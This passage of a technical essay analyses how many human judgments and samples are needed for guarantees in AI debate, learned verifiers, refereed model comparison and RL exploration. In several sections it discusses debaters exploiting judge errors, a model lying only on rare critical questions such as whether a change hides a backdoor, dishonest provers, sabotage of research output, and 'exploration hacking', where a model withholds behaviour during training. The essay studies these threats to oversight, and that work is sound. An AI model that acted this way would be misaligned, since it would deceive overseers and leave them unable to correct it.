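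m ≥ ln(2 × 10¹²/δ) / (2η²).

For η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 6,300 questions. An equilibrium on them is a 0.1-equilibrium on all questions from the same source. With only 200 questions, η rises to 0.28, and a player might gain up to 56 percentage points by switching strategies.

The calculation assumes that the developer can score every pair of strategies on all 6,300 questions, which would take 6.3 × 10¹⁵ verdicts. Checking that one pair is an equilibrium takes fewer because only one player switches at a time, but testing two million alternatives on 6,300 questions still takes about 13 billion verdicts. Only a model judge could supply that many, so the guarantee for the debaters depends on the judge being right about debates that nobody has labelled.

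### When debaters adapt to the judge

Suppose a judge is wrong only when a debater cites a regulation that doesn't exist, which happens in 1 per cent of the labelled debates. Debaters win some debates this way, so training makes the trick more common. Eventually every debate may contain an invented regulation, and the judge would then be wrong every time. The original bound still holds for debates like the labelled ones, where the judge is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but the debaters no longer produce such debates.

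If training makes no transcript more than c times as likely as before, the judge's error rate can rise from ε to at most cε. With ε = 0.01 and c = 20, that limit is 20 per cent. But training is meant to make winning arguments more common, and it can easily make a rare one thousands of times as likely.

The guarantee of Lamb and colleagues has the same limit. The developer has to recompute it whenever the supervised model's weights, system prompt or source of questions changes, and debate training changes the weights at every update. A developer could collect new labels and choose a new judge after each of 100 updates. For all 100 bounds to hold with 95 per cent probability, each round needs about 2,100 labels, or 214,000 in total. Even then, each bound applies only to the debaters before they trained against that judge.

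Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that debaters can also exploit a judge without any training. A model told that a step is wrong can replace it and try again until the verifier accepts. If a verifier accepts 1 per cent of faulty arguments and the attempts are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 100 faulty attempts.

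### Verifiers that hold for every argument

The 2025 paper studies verifiers that read an argument step by step and report the first faulty step. It gives sample bounds for two kinds of guarantee.

A simple verifier has to be right on most arguments from a fixed source. For a finite class of verifiers, the earlier bound of (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled arguments applies. For an infinite class, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The bound grows with the VC dimension times log T, where T is the maximum number of steps, so longer arguments require only slightly more labels. A simple verifier's guarantee does not cover a model that adapts its arguments to the verifier.

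A trustable verifier must reject every faulty argument on most questions, including arguments unlike any in the training data. Only the questions have to come from a fixed source. The amount of training data needed for this guarantee depends on how many correct arguments each question has.

If each question has only a few correct arguments, and the developer can list them all for each training question, the bound is again (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, now counted in questions. Suppose each question has three correct arguments of 20 steps, and each step comes from a list of 1,000. People write 5,100 arguments for 1,700 questions. A program then labels every departure from these arguments as an error, which gives up to 60,000 labelled partial arguments per question without further human work.

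The resulting verifier also rejects sound arguments that aren't on the list, and in ordinary language nobody could list every sound argument, or even every wording of one. Such a verifier may be as hard to learn as the task itself, because when each question has one correct argument, a program can find it by trying possible next steps until the verifier accepts one.

If there are many correct arguments, the developer may have only one random example per question. Balcan and colleagues then use a cautious rule, which accepts an argument only if every verifier consistent with the examples accepts it. The right verifier is always among these, so the rule never accepts a faulty argument on any question. The price is that it rejects some correct ones. Let r be the share of correct arguments it may reject. The proof requires

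(|H| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (r × ε)

examples. With a million candidates, r = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 693 million.

A matching lower bound shows that some classes need a number of examples proportional to |H|. For example, suppose all arguments fall into a million groups, exactly one of which is faulty, and each of a million candidates rejects a different group. Each correct example rules out at most one candidate, so after 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts half of the correct arguments must accept at least 250,000 of the unseen groups, so it accepts the faulty group with probability at least one third.

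Learning takes far fewer examples when the class of candidate verifiers has more structure. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms and each candidate verifier allows a different subset of them, which gives about a million candidates. A correct argument now shows that all the axioms it uses are allowed, and the same guarantee takes about 23,000 examples, ignoring a constant factor. Whether human judgment has a structure like this would matter a great deal, but the paper doesn't examine human judgments.

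### Learning from the verifier's own mistakes

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that arguments come from a fixed source. Its verifier faces an arbitrary sequence of questions and arguments, which may depend on its earlier decisions. After each argument, an expert reveals the first faulty step. Lechner and colleagues' debaters never get such a correction. The paper distinguishes soundness mistakes, in which the verifier accepts a faulty step, from completeness mistakes, in which it rejects a correct one.

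Tolerating even one soundness mistake can greatly reduce the total. For any class of a million verifiers, the paper's bound gives these figures:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Limit on mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

In the class with a million groups of arguments, a verifier that is not allowed to accept any faulty step may have to reject almost every group once. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until the expert points out the faulty group, then reject only that group.

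The paper then uses the verifier to filter the steps of a weak model. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step argument correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. With a good verifier, the model can retry each step until the verifier accepts it, answering "I don't know" if a step takes too many attempts.

Let M_s and M_c be the limits on soundness and completeness mistakes, and M their sum. Let L be the number of steps, N the number of models that propose steps, and α the probability that at least one of the models is able to reach for a correct next step. Up to a constant factor, training and testing the verifier takes at most

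(M/ε) × M/(min(M_s, M_c) + 1) × ln(M/δ) × (LN/α) × ln(LN/δ)

expert judgments of single steps. Take M_s = 1, M_c = 99, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and one model with L = 10 and α = 0.5. The formula gives about 40 million judgments on 4,800 questions. In return, with 95 per cent probability, the system gives a faulty argument on at most 0.1 per cent of questions and says "I don't know" on at most 15 per cent.

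Learning accounts for only about 106,000 of the 40 million judgments. The rest go to testing up to 100 versions of the verifier on fresh questions, so a way to select a version with far fewer judgments would eliminate almost the whole total. Experts also don't need to answer in person if each question has a short list of correct arguments. A program can look up each step in the list, so people only have to write the lists for the 4,800 questions.

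These judgments have to be about steps the model proposes while working with the learning verifier. Balcan and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that changes its behaviour when the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step. From then on, half of the steps it proposes are the same faulty step. A perfect verifier never makes that mistake, so transcripts recorded with one almost never contain the faulty step, and a learner that studies only these transcripts doesn't learn to reject it.

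Such a learner trains on m recorded transcripts, and the class has n ordinary steps, a fixed share of them faulty. By the theorem, the learner either wrongly rejects a correct step in at least 3/64 of its interactions or accepts a faulty step in at least a constant times n/m of them. Interactive training reduces the second error rate to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The constant is at most 0.0012, so the theorem establishes an advantage for interactive training only on large problems. With n = 100,000 and a target of one accepted faulty step in a million interactions, training on recorded transcripts needs at least 117 million of them. Interactive training needs about 3.5 million questions, before constants and logarithms, if it may wrongly reject a correct step 4 per cent of the time. With n = 1,000 and a target of one in 10,000, the lower bound is 11,700 transcripts, while the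 bound for interactive training is about 35,000 questions.

The same problem could arise in debate. If people judge a set of debates and a model judge learns from their verdicts, the data contain no debates in which the debaters react to the model judge's errors. A developer would need to reserve some human judging for debates produced later, when the debaters train against the model judge. The theorem doesn't fully cover this case, because it assumes that the model proposing the steps reacts to feedback only within a question and starts afresh on the next. The limits on mistakes hold for any sequence of arguments, even from debaters in training, but the error rate on new questions holds only if the debaters stop changing.

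### Where the remaining errors fall

None of the guarantees that allow an error rate of ε determines which questions the model gets wrong. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, objects in its alignment research agenda that learning theory usually treats these errors as random, although a sufficiently capable model could choose which questions to get wrong.

Suppose one question in 10,000 is critical, such as whether a change to a security system contains a backdoor. A model that lied on every critical question and answered all the others correctly would have an error rate of 0.01 per cent, far below a limit of 1 per cent. If a group of questions makes up a share p of the total, an overall error rate of ε allows an error rate of up to ε/p within the group, so when p is smaller than ε, the model could get every question in the group wrong. The 6,300 training questions in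 the earlier example would contain fewer than one critical question on average, so training would hardly ever penalize the lie.

Taking a majority vote among several copies of the model doesn't help, because copies that all recognise a critical question can all lie about it. If the copies instead made errors independently, each 1 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 would almost never be wrong.

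A model has to recognise the critical questions to do this, and not every model necessarily can or would. But a developer who wants a guarantee can't rule it out from the average error rate. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, similarly points out that continuing to train a model while people use it reduces the difference between training and use but limits only the average error, so a single error could still occur.

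The developer could demand a much lower error rate. Limiting errors on the critical questions to 1 per cent requires an overall ε of one in a million. For the judge chosen from a million candidates, that takes about 17 million labels instead of 1,700. If the developer can find or write critical questions, 1,700 labels on those alone give the same limit. But the model might use some other feature to decide when to lie. UK AISI lists this as the problem of "eliciting bad contexts", or whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously.

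A worst-case guarantee has to hold for each question separately. The cautious rule from the 2025 paper provides one because it never accepts a faulty argument. A model that chooses where to fail can only cause refusals, which may cause problems but don't mislead anyone. The guarantee requires that the class contain the right verifier and that every training example be correct. If a person mistakes one faulty argument for a correct one, the developer discards the right verifier and the guarantee is lost.

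People do make such mistakes, and a debater could steer the debate towards them. In a discussion of its agenda, UK AISI describes a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some unknown share ε of the questions they are asked. The protocol would then check whether errors on that share of questions could, in the worst case, reverse the conclusion, and report uncertainty if they could. Li and colleagues' sensitivity limit does something similar for errors in Alice's answers.

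For conclusions that fail this test, the remaining option is to limit the damage. UK AISI lists as open problems whether developers can restrict what a system can do when it fails, and whether overseers could examine its proposed actions before it carries them out. A third open problem on its list is whether a model can decline risky questions without depriving the overseer of the examples it most needs to learn from.

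## Choosing between two trained models with rival provers

Training often leaves a developer with two versions of a model and no easy way to tell which is better. A developer who tests both on labelled questions needs about 10,000 labels to compare their error rates to within one percentage point. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows that two rival provers can reduce this to a single label if one of them is honest.

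### Additive and multiplicative error

In refereed learning, a learner must choose the better of two black-box models, which it can run but not inspect. Finding the true answer for even one input is expensive. Canetti and colleagues give the example of predicting how proteins interact. To check one prediction, a laboratory may have to make the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope.

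A model's loss is the share of inputs it gets wrong, counting each input as often as it occurs. With probability at least 1 − β, the learner has to choose a model for which

loss of the chosen model ≤ α × loss of the better model + η.

The error is purely additive if α is 1, and purely multiplicative if η is 0 and α is 1 + ε. Suppose one model is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs and the other on 0.9 per cent. With an additive error of η = 0.01, the learner may choose either, because they differ by less than one percentage point. With a multiplicative error of ε = 0.5, it must choose the first, because 0.9 is more than 1.5 times 0.1. Canetti and colleagues note that under an additive standard, a prover who profits when its model wins has little reason to reduce the model's loss below η.

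### Settling one disagreement

The protocol for additive error is simple.

1. The learner draws random inputs and sends them to both provers.
2. For each input in turn, both provers report the true answer.
3. The first time they disagree, the learner finds the true answer itself. From then on, it uses only the answers of the prover who was right.
4. It chooses the model with fewer errors on these inputs.

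The honest prover is always right, so any answer on which both provers agree is correct, and checking their first disagreement reveals which one is lying. As in debate with cross-examination, the opponents reduce a long record to one point to check. For η = 0.01, each prover reports about 1/η² = 10,000 answers, ignoring constants, and the learner queries the truth at most once.

Allowing both multiplicative and additive error also reduces the provers' work. Only inputs on which the two models differ can show which is better, and the learner can find these by running the models. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the choice matters only if one model's loss is more than 1.5 times the other's plus one percentage point. The models then differ on more than 1 per cent of inputs. The learner draws (1 + 1/ε²)/η = 500 unlabelled inputs, and the models differ on at least five of them on average. The provers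 report the true answers for five of the inputs on which the models differ, and the learner again makes at most one query.

Comparing these five answers with the original 10,000 labels exaggerates what the provers contribute, because the guarantees differ. If the models are wrong on 10 and 15 per cent of inputs, the learner must choose the first under the additive standard, but may choose either under the mixed one, since 15 is less than 1.5 × 10 + 1. A learner without provers could adopt the mixed standard too, and would need only about five labels. For the same guarantee, the provers reduce the number of labels needed by four out of five under the mixed standard, and by 9,999 out of 10,000 under the additive one.

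Five answers are also too few in practice. At ε = 0.5, the worse model may be wrong on only about 60 per cent of the inputs where the two differ. The model that does better on five such inputs is then the better model only 68 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 65 answers, and roughly 6,500 unlabelled inputs if the models differ on 1 per cent of them. The provers supply the extra answers, so the learner still makes only one query. (The printed protocol draws a number of inputs that grows with 1/η², but a standard bound for rare events supports the 1/η in the stated result.)

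### Models that differ on very few inputs

Suppose the inputs are 40 bits long, so there are about 1.1 trillion of them, and the two models differ on only 1,000. A learner drawing inputs at random would find a difference about once in a billion draws. It could ask the provers for inputs on which the models differ, but a dishonest prover would select those that favour one model. Certifiable sampling lets the learner, with the provers' help, draw at random from all the inputs on which the models differ.

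The learner first needs to know how many inputs the two models disagree on. It uses the method of the 2018 prime-counting debate. One prover claims, for example, that there are 1,000 such inputs. After 40 rounds of halving the set of inputs, a single input remains, and the learner runs both models on it. The provers then swap roles.

To draw one of the 1,000 inputs, the learner picks a random number from 1 to 1,000, say 417. Each prover names the 417th input, in numerical order, on which the models differ. The learner runs both models on the named input to confirm that they differ, then repeats the counting procedure to confirm that exactly 416 such inputs come before it. Only one input passes both tests, so neither prover can influence the draw. If some inputs occur more often than others, the learner instead picks a random point between zero and the inputs' total probability, and the provers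 name the input whose share of that range contains the point.

About 1 + 1/ε² such draws, again ignoring constants, are enough for a purely multiplicative guarantee. The learner's running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The learner can also have the provers run the models, which leaves it with one query in total. According to Canetti and colleagues, a learner with a single prover would have to find the true answer for almost every possible input to get a comparable guarantee.

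For losses that measure how far an answer is from the truth, the guaranteed factor rises from 1 + ε to 3 + ε. In this case, the learner draws inputs more often when the two models' answers are further apart, because at least one answer must then be far from the truth.

The provers do most of the computation. Without prior knowledge of the models, they have to run both on every possible input to find the differences. At a million inputs per second, that takes about 13 days for 40-bit inputs. With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ inputs, far too many to try. The task is manageable if the models have a simple structure that the provers know. For example, if each model's answer depends on only ten known bits of the input, the provers need to try at most 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, however long the input is.

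### Limits on what provers can save

One query is enough only if the learner can choose which true answer to look up. If it sees true answers only for random inputs, it needs at least a constant times 1/η of them, even with two provers. Suppose two models differ on a single input, which occurs slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, and one of the models is always right. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the other model were right. The learner can't tell which prover is lying until that input comes up, which takes about 100 draws.

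A similar limit applies if the learner can look up any true answer but knows the distribution of inputs only from samples. Suppose each model is wrong on a different input, and only one of those inputs ever occurs. The true answers don't show which model is better, because the provers disagree about which input occurs. The learner again needs about 1/η draws, though these can be unlabelled. This case is more realistic for a developer, who usually knows what users will ask only from examples.

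Canetti and colleagues also show that purely multiplicative error requires exponential computation in general, even when everyone can read the models' code. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes/no variables can be set to satisfy a set of constraints. Computer scientists generally assume that its hardest cases take exponential time.

Given a 3-SAT problem, suppose one model accepts the settings that satisfy every constraint and have "yes" for the first variable, and the other accepts those that satisfy every constraint and have "no". A coin toss decides which model counts as the true one. If no setting satisfies the constraints, the models are identical, so the learner picks the true one half the time. If some setting does, the models differ and the true one has zero loss, so the learner must pick it at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the experiment shows which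 case holds. If the provers and learner always worked quickly, they could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Checking a single prover

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, had already studied a verifier with one untrusted prover. They called the problem PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from random examples. The prover proposes a model, and the verifier must either reject it or be confident that its loss is at most ε above that of the best model in a given class. Unlike the bounds for learned verifiers, these results are about how much data a fixed verifier needs to check a model someone else trained.

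If the best model in the class makes no errors, the verifier only has to test the proposed model on a few examples. Otherwise it also needs to know how well the best model does, because a loss of 15 per cent could be excellent or poor depending on the alternatives.

For one class of models, Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with a certificate that no model in the class can do better. Consider rules that say "yes" above some cutoff and "no" below it. Suppose 15 per cent of all examples score below 40 and are labelled "yes", and another 15 per cent score above 60 and are labelled "no". A cutoff below 40 gets the second group wrong, and a cutoff of 40 or more gets the first group wrong, so every rule has a loss of at least 15 per cent. The verifier can check the sizes of the two groups with a few samples.

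For rules with d separate cutoffs, the prover supplies d such certificates. The verifier can check them all with about √d samples, while learning the rule takes about d. With d = 10,000, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the proposed model's loss may be up to twice the best possible plus ε. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which verifying takes about as many samples as learning. Mutreja (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proves a lower bound of order √d on the number of samples needed to verify classes of VC dimension d.

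The number of labels can be much smaller than the number of samples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. With an efficient prover, the protocol needs about 2ᵏ examples for functions that depend on k bits of the input, however long the input is.

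To compare two given models, the verifier can use a simpler method, which is to ask the prover to label a mix of about 1/η inputs whose true answers the verifier knows and 1/η² others. The known inputs serve as hidden checks. With η = 0.01, a prover who gives false labels for 1 per cent of the inputs has a 63 per cent chance of being caught by 100 checks and a 95 per cent chance with 300. False labels for fewer inputs hardly change the measured losses. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses similar spot checks for estimates of how training examples affect a model, and reduces the verifier's work from about 1/ε³ to 1/ε².

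The table compares the methods for η = 0.01, without constants.

| Method | True answers the learner finds | True answers each prover reports |
|---|---|---|
| No prover, additive error | 10,000 | none |
| One prover, additive error | 100 | 10,000 |
| Two provers, additive error | 1 | 10,000 |
| No prover, mixed error (ε = 0.5) | 5 | none |
| Two provers, mixed error (ε = 0.5) | 1 | 5 |

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, find the same proportions when a model's owner has to prove a claim about its accuracy to an auditor. If g is the gap between the largest error in the claim that the auditor tolerates and the smallest it must catch, the owner evaluates about 1/g² outputs and the auditor about 1/g. The paper proves that no protocol with a single prover can do better.

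The analysis also allows the owner and auditor to label a share κ of outputs differently, which shrinks the usable gap from g to g − 2κ. When g = 0.1 and they disagree on 4 per cent of outputs, the auditor needs about 250 evaluations instead of 10, and the owner needs 2,500 instead of 100. At 5 per cent disagreement, the gap is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

### One honest prover and one correct answer

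Canetti and colleagues' protocol makes no such allowance for disagreement. It assumes that the correct answer to a query is always the same, so the learner can safely decide which prover to believe from a single query. With a human judge, a dishonest prover could answer truthfully until it reached an input that people tend to misjudge, then give the popular wrong answer. The judge would confirm that answer, and the learner would believe the dishonest prover about everything else.

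If the learner instead collected 10,000 labels itself and 1 per cent were wrong, each model's measured loss would change by at most one percentage point. Asking five people to settle the dispute reduces random errors from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but it doesn't reduce errors that the five people share. The learner could make the attack harder by collecting all the answers before checking any, then checking a randomly chosen disagreement.

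The assumption that one prover is honest matters just as much. If both lie, but about different inputs, the learner exposes one and then believes the other. Canetti and colleagues suggest asking the exposed prover which of its rival's answers were false, then making one more query. But no query will reveal a false answer on which both provers agree, and two copies of the same language model may well make the same mistake.

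Canetti and colleagues say that such protocols often seem to work even when both provers pursue only their own interests. As evidence, they cite a related protocol in commercial use that gives competing parties an incentive to be truthful. That protocol checks computations that a machine can repeat exactly, so its success is weak evidence of how well such protocols would work on questions of human judgment.

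The provers also need a way to get the true answers. Under the additive standard, two laboratories would each run 10,000 experiments so that the learner could run one. If the provers are AI models that predict human judgments, the honest one has to predict every answer correctly, because a single mistake could make it look like the liar.

Both candidate models must already exist, so the protocol doesn't reduce the number of judgments needed to train them. A developer could use it to choose among 128 saved versions of a debater in a seven-round knockout tournament. With ε = 0.5 in each comparison and no additive error, the winner's loss could be up to about 17 times (1.5⁷) that of the best version. Keeping the total factor to 1.5 requires an ε of about 0.06 and, ignoring constant factors, about 280 true answers per comparison. The guarantee is only relative to the candidates, so if every version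 is wrong on at least half of the questions, the winner will be too.

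## Whether training ever tries the winning arguments

Comparing saved versions of a debater can reveal only the best arguments that some version already makes. If no version makes the winning argument, the judge can't reward it, and training may settle on weaker arguments. In their safety case sketch from UK AISI, Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap in their own argument for debate training.

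### The chain of claims

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In this sketch, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, let it run for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. The main danger considered is sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

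Four claims lead from debate training to safety.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where no other strategy would earn either of them much more.
2. Close to such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, continued debate training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

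The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes 50, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with ε at 1 per cent. It then takes about 10 bad actions per run, too few for sabotage. (A model that places its errors strategically could save them for one run, unless retraining catches them first.)

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that expands every possible argument and counter-argument and asks simulated human judges about each branch. Debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with far fewer resources. They have no evidence yet that the procedure's answers would stay the same under small disturbances, and they expect good human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the case.

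The first claim requires that an efficient pair of models near equilibrium exists, that training has stopped improving, and that it stopped close to a global equilibrium. The proofs for prover-estimator debate partly support the first condition, and a developer can check the second by seeing whether rewards have leveled off. The third is the hardest. Buhl and colleagues' only evidence that training can find the equilibrium is a result for games small enough to write out as a table. They believe the main danger is a model that avoids certain strategies on purpose, but they call this "mostly a hunch". Overall, they judge their argument "not that strong with current techniques".

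### What an exploration guarantee must say

An exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters are in an α-equilibrium for a small enough α, meaning that no debater could gain more than α by switching to any other strategy, however different. When rewards level off, the developer learns only that small changes to the models no longer help, and a very different argument still might.

The protocol determines how small α has to be. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, α was 0.000005, and an honest Alice earned only about 0.001 per debate. A guarantee that only ruled out missed rewards above 0.001 would be 200 times too weak, and Alice could meet it while missing everything honesty earns.

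Buhl and colleagues see it as an advantage of this approach that the developer doesn't have to define or detect scheming. But they add that the guarantee is much more useful if the reward is reliable. If the judge makes systematic errors, more exploration also turns up more arguments that fool the judge.

### A million debates before the first reward

Suppose Alice produces a particular winning argument with probability p in each debate. The probability that it appears at least once in m debates is

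1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a winning argument has probability p = 10⁻⁶ of appearing in any one debate, the chance that it has appeared at least once is 63 per cent after a million debates and 95 per cent after three million. On average, it first appears after a million debates, which take about 33,000 hours to judge at two minutes each.

Probabilities this small arise easily. If an argument has six steps and Alice has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right, p is 10⁻⁶. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning.

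Also, Bob can only practise a refutation when Alice tells the lie it refutes. If she tells it in 1 per cent of debates and he thinks of the refutation once in 10,000 attempts, it takes a million debates on average before he refutes it. If training makes Alice more honest, so that she tells this lie in only one debate in 10,000, it takes 100 million.

The formula also assumes that p stays constant, but p keeps changing during training. If a mediocre argument wins 60 per cent of debates, training makes it more common, often at the expense of a rare argument that would win 90 per cent. The first reward for the better argument may then come much later than the formula predicts.

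### How pretraining raises the odds

A model that picked 20 words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 would write a given 20-word argument with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Pretraining on human text makes sensible arguments far more likely. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this by comparing the pretrained model π̂ with a standard π, such as a skilled debater:

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

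where x is a random question and y is the skilled debater's response. Cov_N is thus the share of skilled responses that are at least N times rarer in the model, so lower values are better. If the skilled debater raises the passport problem half the time and the model raises it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio is 5,000. This response counts against the model at N = 1,000 but not at N = 10,000.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low value on their measure of coverage (lower is better) is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best, to work. They say it is "less well understood" whether reinforcement learning needs this too. They also prove that next-word prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves its own training loss. Coverage doesn't have to get worse as responses get longer, which is encouraging for long arguments. But in their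 experiments on a graph problem, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving.

Their theory assumes that the pretraining text contains good responses reasonably often. Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer reliably, so this assumption is doubtful there. The individual steps of an argument may still be common in the text even if nobody has ever combined them.

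In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded language models for producing a particular film quotation, with no partial credit.

| Model | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
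| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At 0.48 per cent, the quotation should appear about once in 208 attempts, yet Clay and colleagues count this run as a failure. The average wait of 1/p attempts is therefore only a minimum, because the model also has to learn from its rare successes before other updates outweigh them. There is no fixed threshold for p either. On a competition mathematics problem, another model started at 3.92 per cent, slightly above the successful case in the table, and reached only 10.2 per cent.

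Unreliable verdicts can harm training. When Clay and colleagues trained a model on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, its responses became slightly more predictable, and its accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 86 to about 32 per cent.

### Paying with samples instead of verdicts

A model can generate arguments without a human judging them, so Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count verdicts and samples separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the ideal trained model to its probability under the base model, where training starts. If the ideal model used an argument half the time and the base model used it once in two million attempts, C would be at least a million.

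Common training methods explore passively, asking for verdicts on whatever the current model happens to write. On some problems, such a method needs about C verdicts. Active exploration deliberately looks for informative responses, and the number of verdicts it needs doesn't have to depend on C. But Foster and colleagues prove that the cost of a poor base model doesn't disappear. In their hard cases, any algorithm must either get verdicts on at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw about C samples. (Both lower bounds have a ceiling that depends on how far training may move the model from its base.)

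Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, moves the cost from verdicts to samples.

1. It draws pairs of responses from the base model and describes each response by d numbers, called features.
2. It asks for verdicts only if the two responses differ in a way that earlier verdicts don't cover.
3. It fits a formula that predicts rewards from the features.
4. It uses the predictions to select promising responses from further samples, gets verdicts on some of them and improves the formula.

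With d = 10, rewards between 0 and 1, and both the accuracy ε and the penalty weight β (explained below) set to 0.05, its bound is about 40,000 verdicts, ignoring constants and logarithms. If C is a million, a passive method may need a million verdicts. But the corresponding bound on samples is 6 × 10¹⁷, so the guarantee reduces judging only by requiring an infeasible amount of computation. A better analysis might lower the bound on samples, though not below about C in the worst case.

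The algorithm also requires differences in reward to be a weighted sum of the features. Nobody has shown that human reactions to arguments have this form, and in debate the reward also depends on an opponent that keeps changing.

Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving far from the base model, and this can keep training from reaching equilibrium even with unlimited verdicts. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model that maximises the penalised reward gives any response at most e^(1/β) times as often as the base model does. For β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so an argument that starts with probability 10⁻⁶ can't rise above 2.2 per cent, even if it wins every time.

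### Learning from stored debates

A developer may also want to reuse old verdicts instead of collecting new ones. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) asked which collections of past games contain enough information to find an equilibrium. Data that cover the best strategy are enough when only one player learns, but with two players, even data that cover the equilibrium may not be enough.

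Suppose Alice and Bob each have two strategies, and the stored debates give the following win rates for Alice.

| | Bob disputes the wording | Bob cites a precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cites the lease | 25% | 50% |
| Alice cites local custom | no data | 75% |

If Alice would never win with the missing pairing, the equilibrium is the lease against the dispute over wording. Her win rate would fall from 25 per cent to zero if she switched to custom, and rise to 50 per cent if Bob switched to the precedent. If Alice would always win with the missing pairing, the equilibrium is custom against the precedent. The data include both of these equilibria, but more debates with the same three pairings cannot show which is the actual one. Whatever strategies the learner chooses, in one of the two cases the players' possible gains from switching add up to at least 25 percentage points.

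The data must therefore include Alice's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of Bob's, and Bob's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of hers. This condition is called unilateral coverage. With 1,000 strategies a side and a single equilibrium pair, it requires 1,000 + 1,000 − 1 = 1,999 of the 1,000,000 pairings. In the four-message debate, it requires 199 of the 10,000 transcripts.

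Cui and Du prove that no weaker condition on the data is enough in general, and they give an algorithm that works under this one. It calculates Alice's strategy from win rates lowered to allow for uncertainty, and Bob's from win rates raised for the same reason. The adjustments are largest for rarely seen pairings.

The number of stored debates needed grows with C*/ε², where C* measures how rare the necessary pairings are in the data. If one of these pairings makes up a millionth of the debates, C* is at least a million. For games with a penalty like β, *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) both replace 1/ε² with 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, this reduces that factor from 10,000 to 100. However, *Beyond Pessimism* still assumes unilateral coverage.

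A developer can't simply collect the 1,999 pairings, because nobody knows in advance which strategies form the equilibrium. Debates between two well-trained models are also a poor source, because they pit strong arguments against strong replies and rarely show what happens when a debater tries a bad argument. New self-play can fill such gaps, and balanced exploration does so systematically, but only in games small enough to list every position.

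### When a model holds back

The calculations so far assume that p reflects what the model can do. A sufficiently capable model might withhold some behaviour during training so that training doesn't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. In that case, a million more debates may not produce the missing argument, and we can no longer infer from the model's samples what it could have said. Debates stored from such a model may also lack the pairings that the guarantee needs.

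Buhl and colleagues write that they know "very little about how serious a problem" this is. The film-quotation runs show that training can also stall just because a behaviour is rare. A developer who sees only the rewards can't tell the two causes apart.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

Showing a model the desired behaviour works well. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that included the quotation, which raised the probability that the model produced it from zero to 42.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100 per cent. To write such examples for a debate, someone would already have to know the winning argument.

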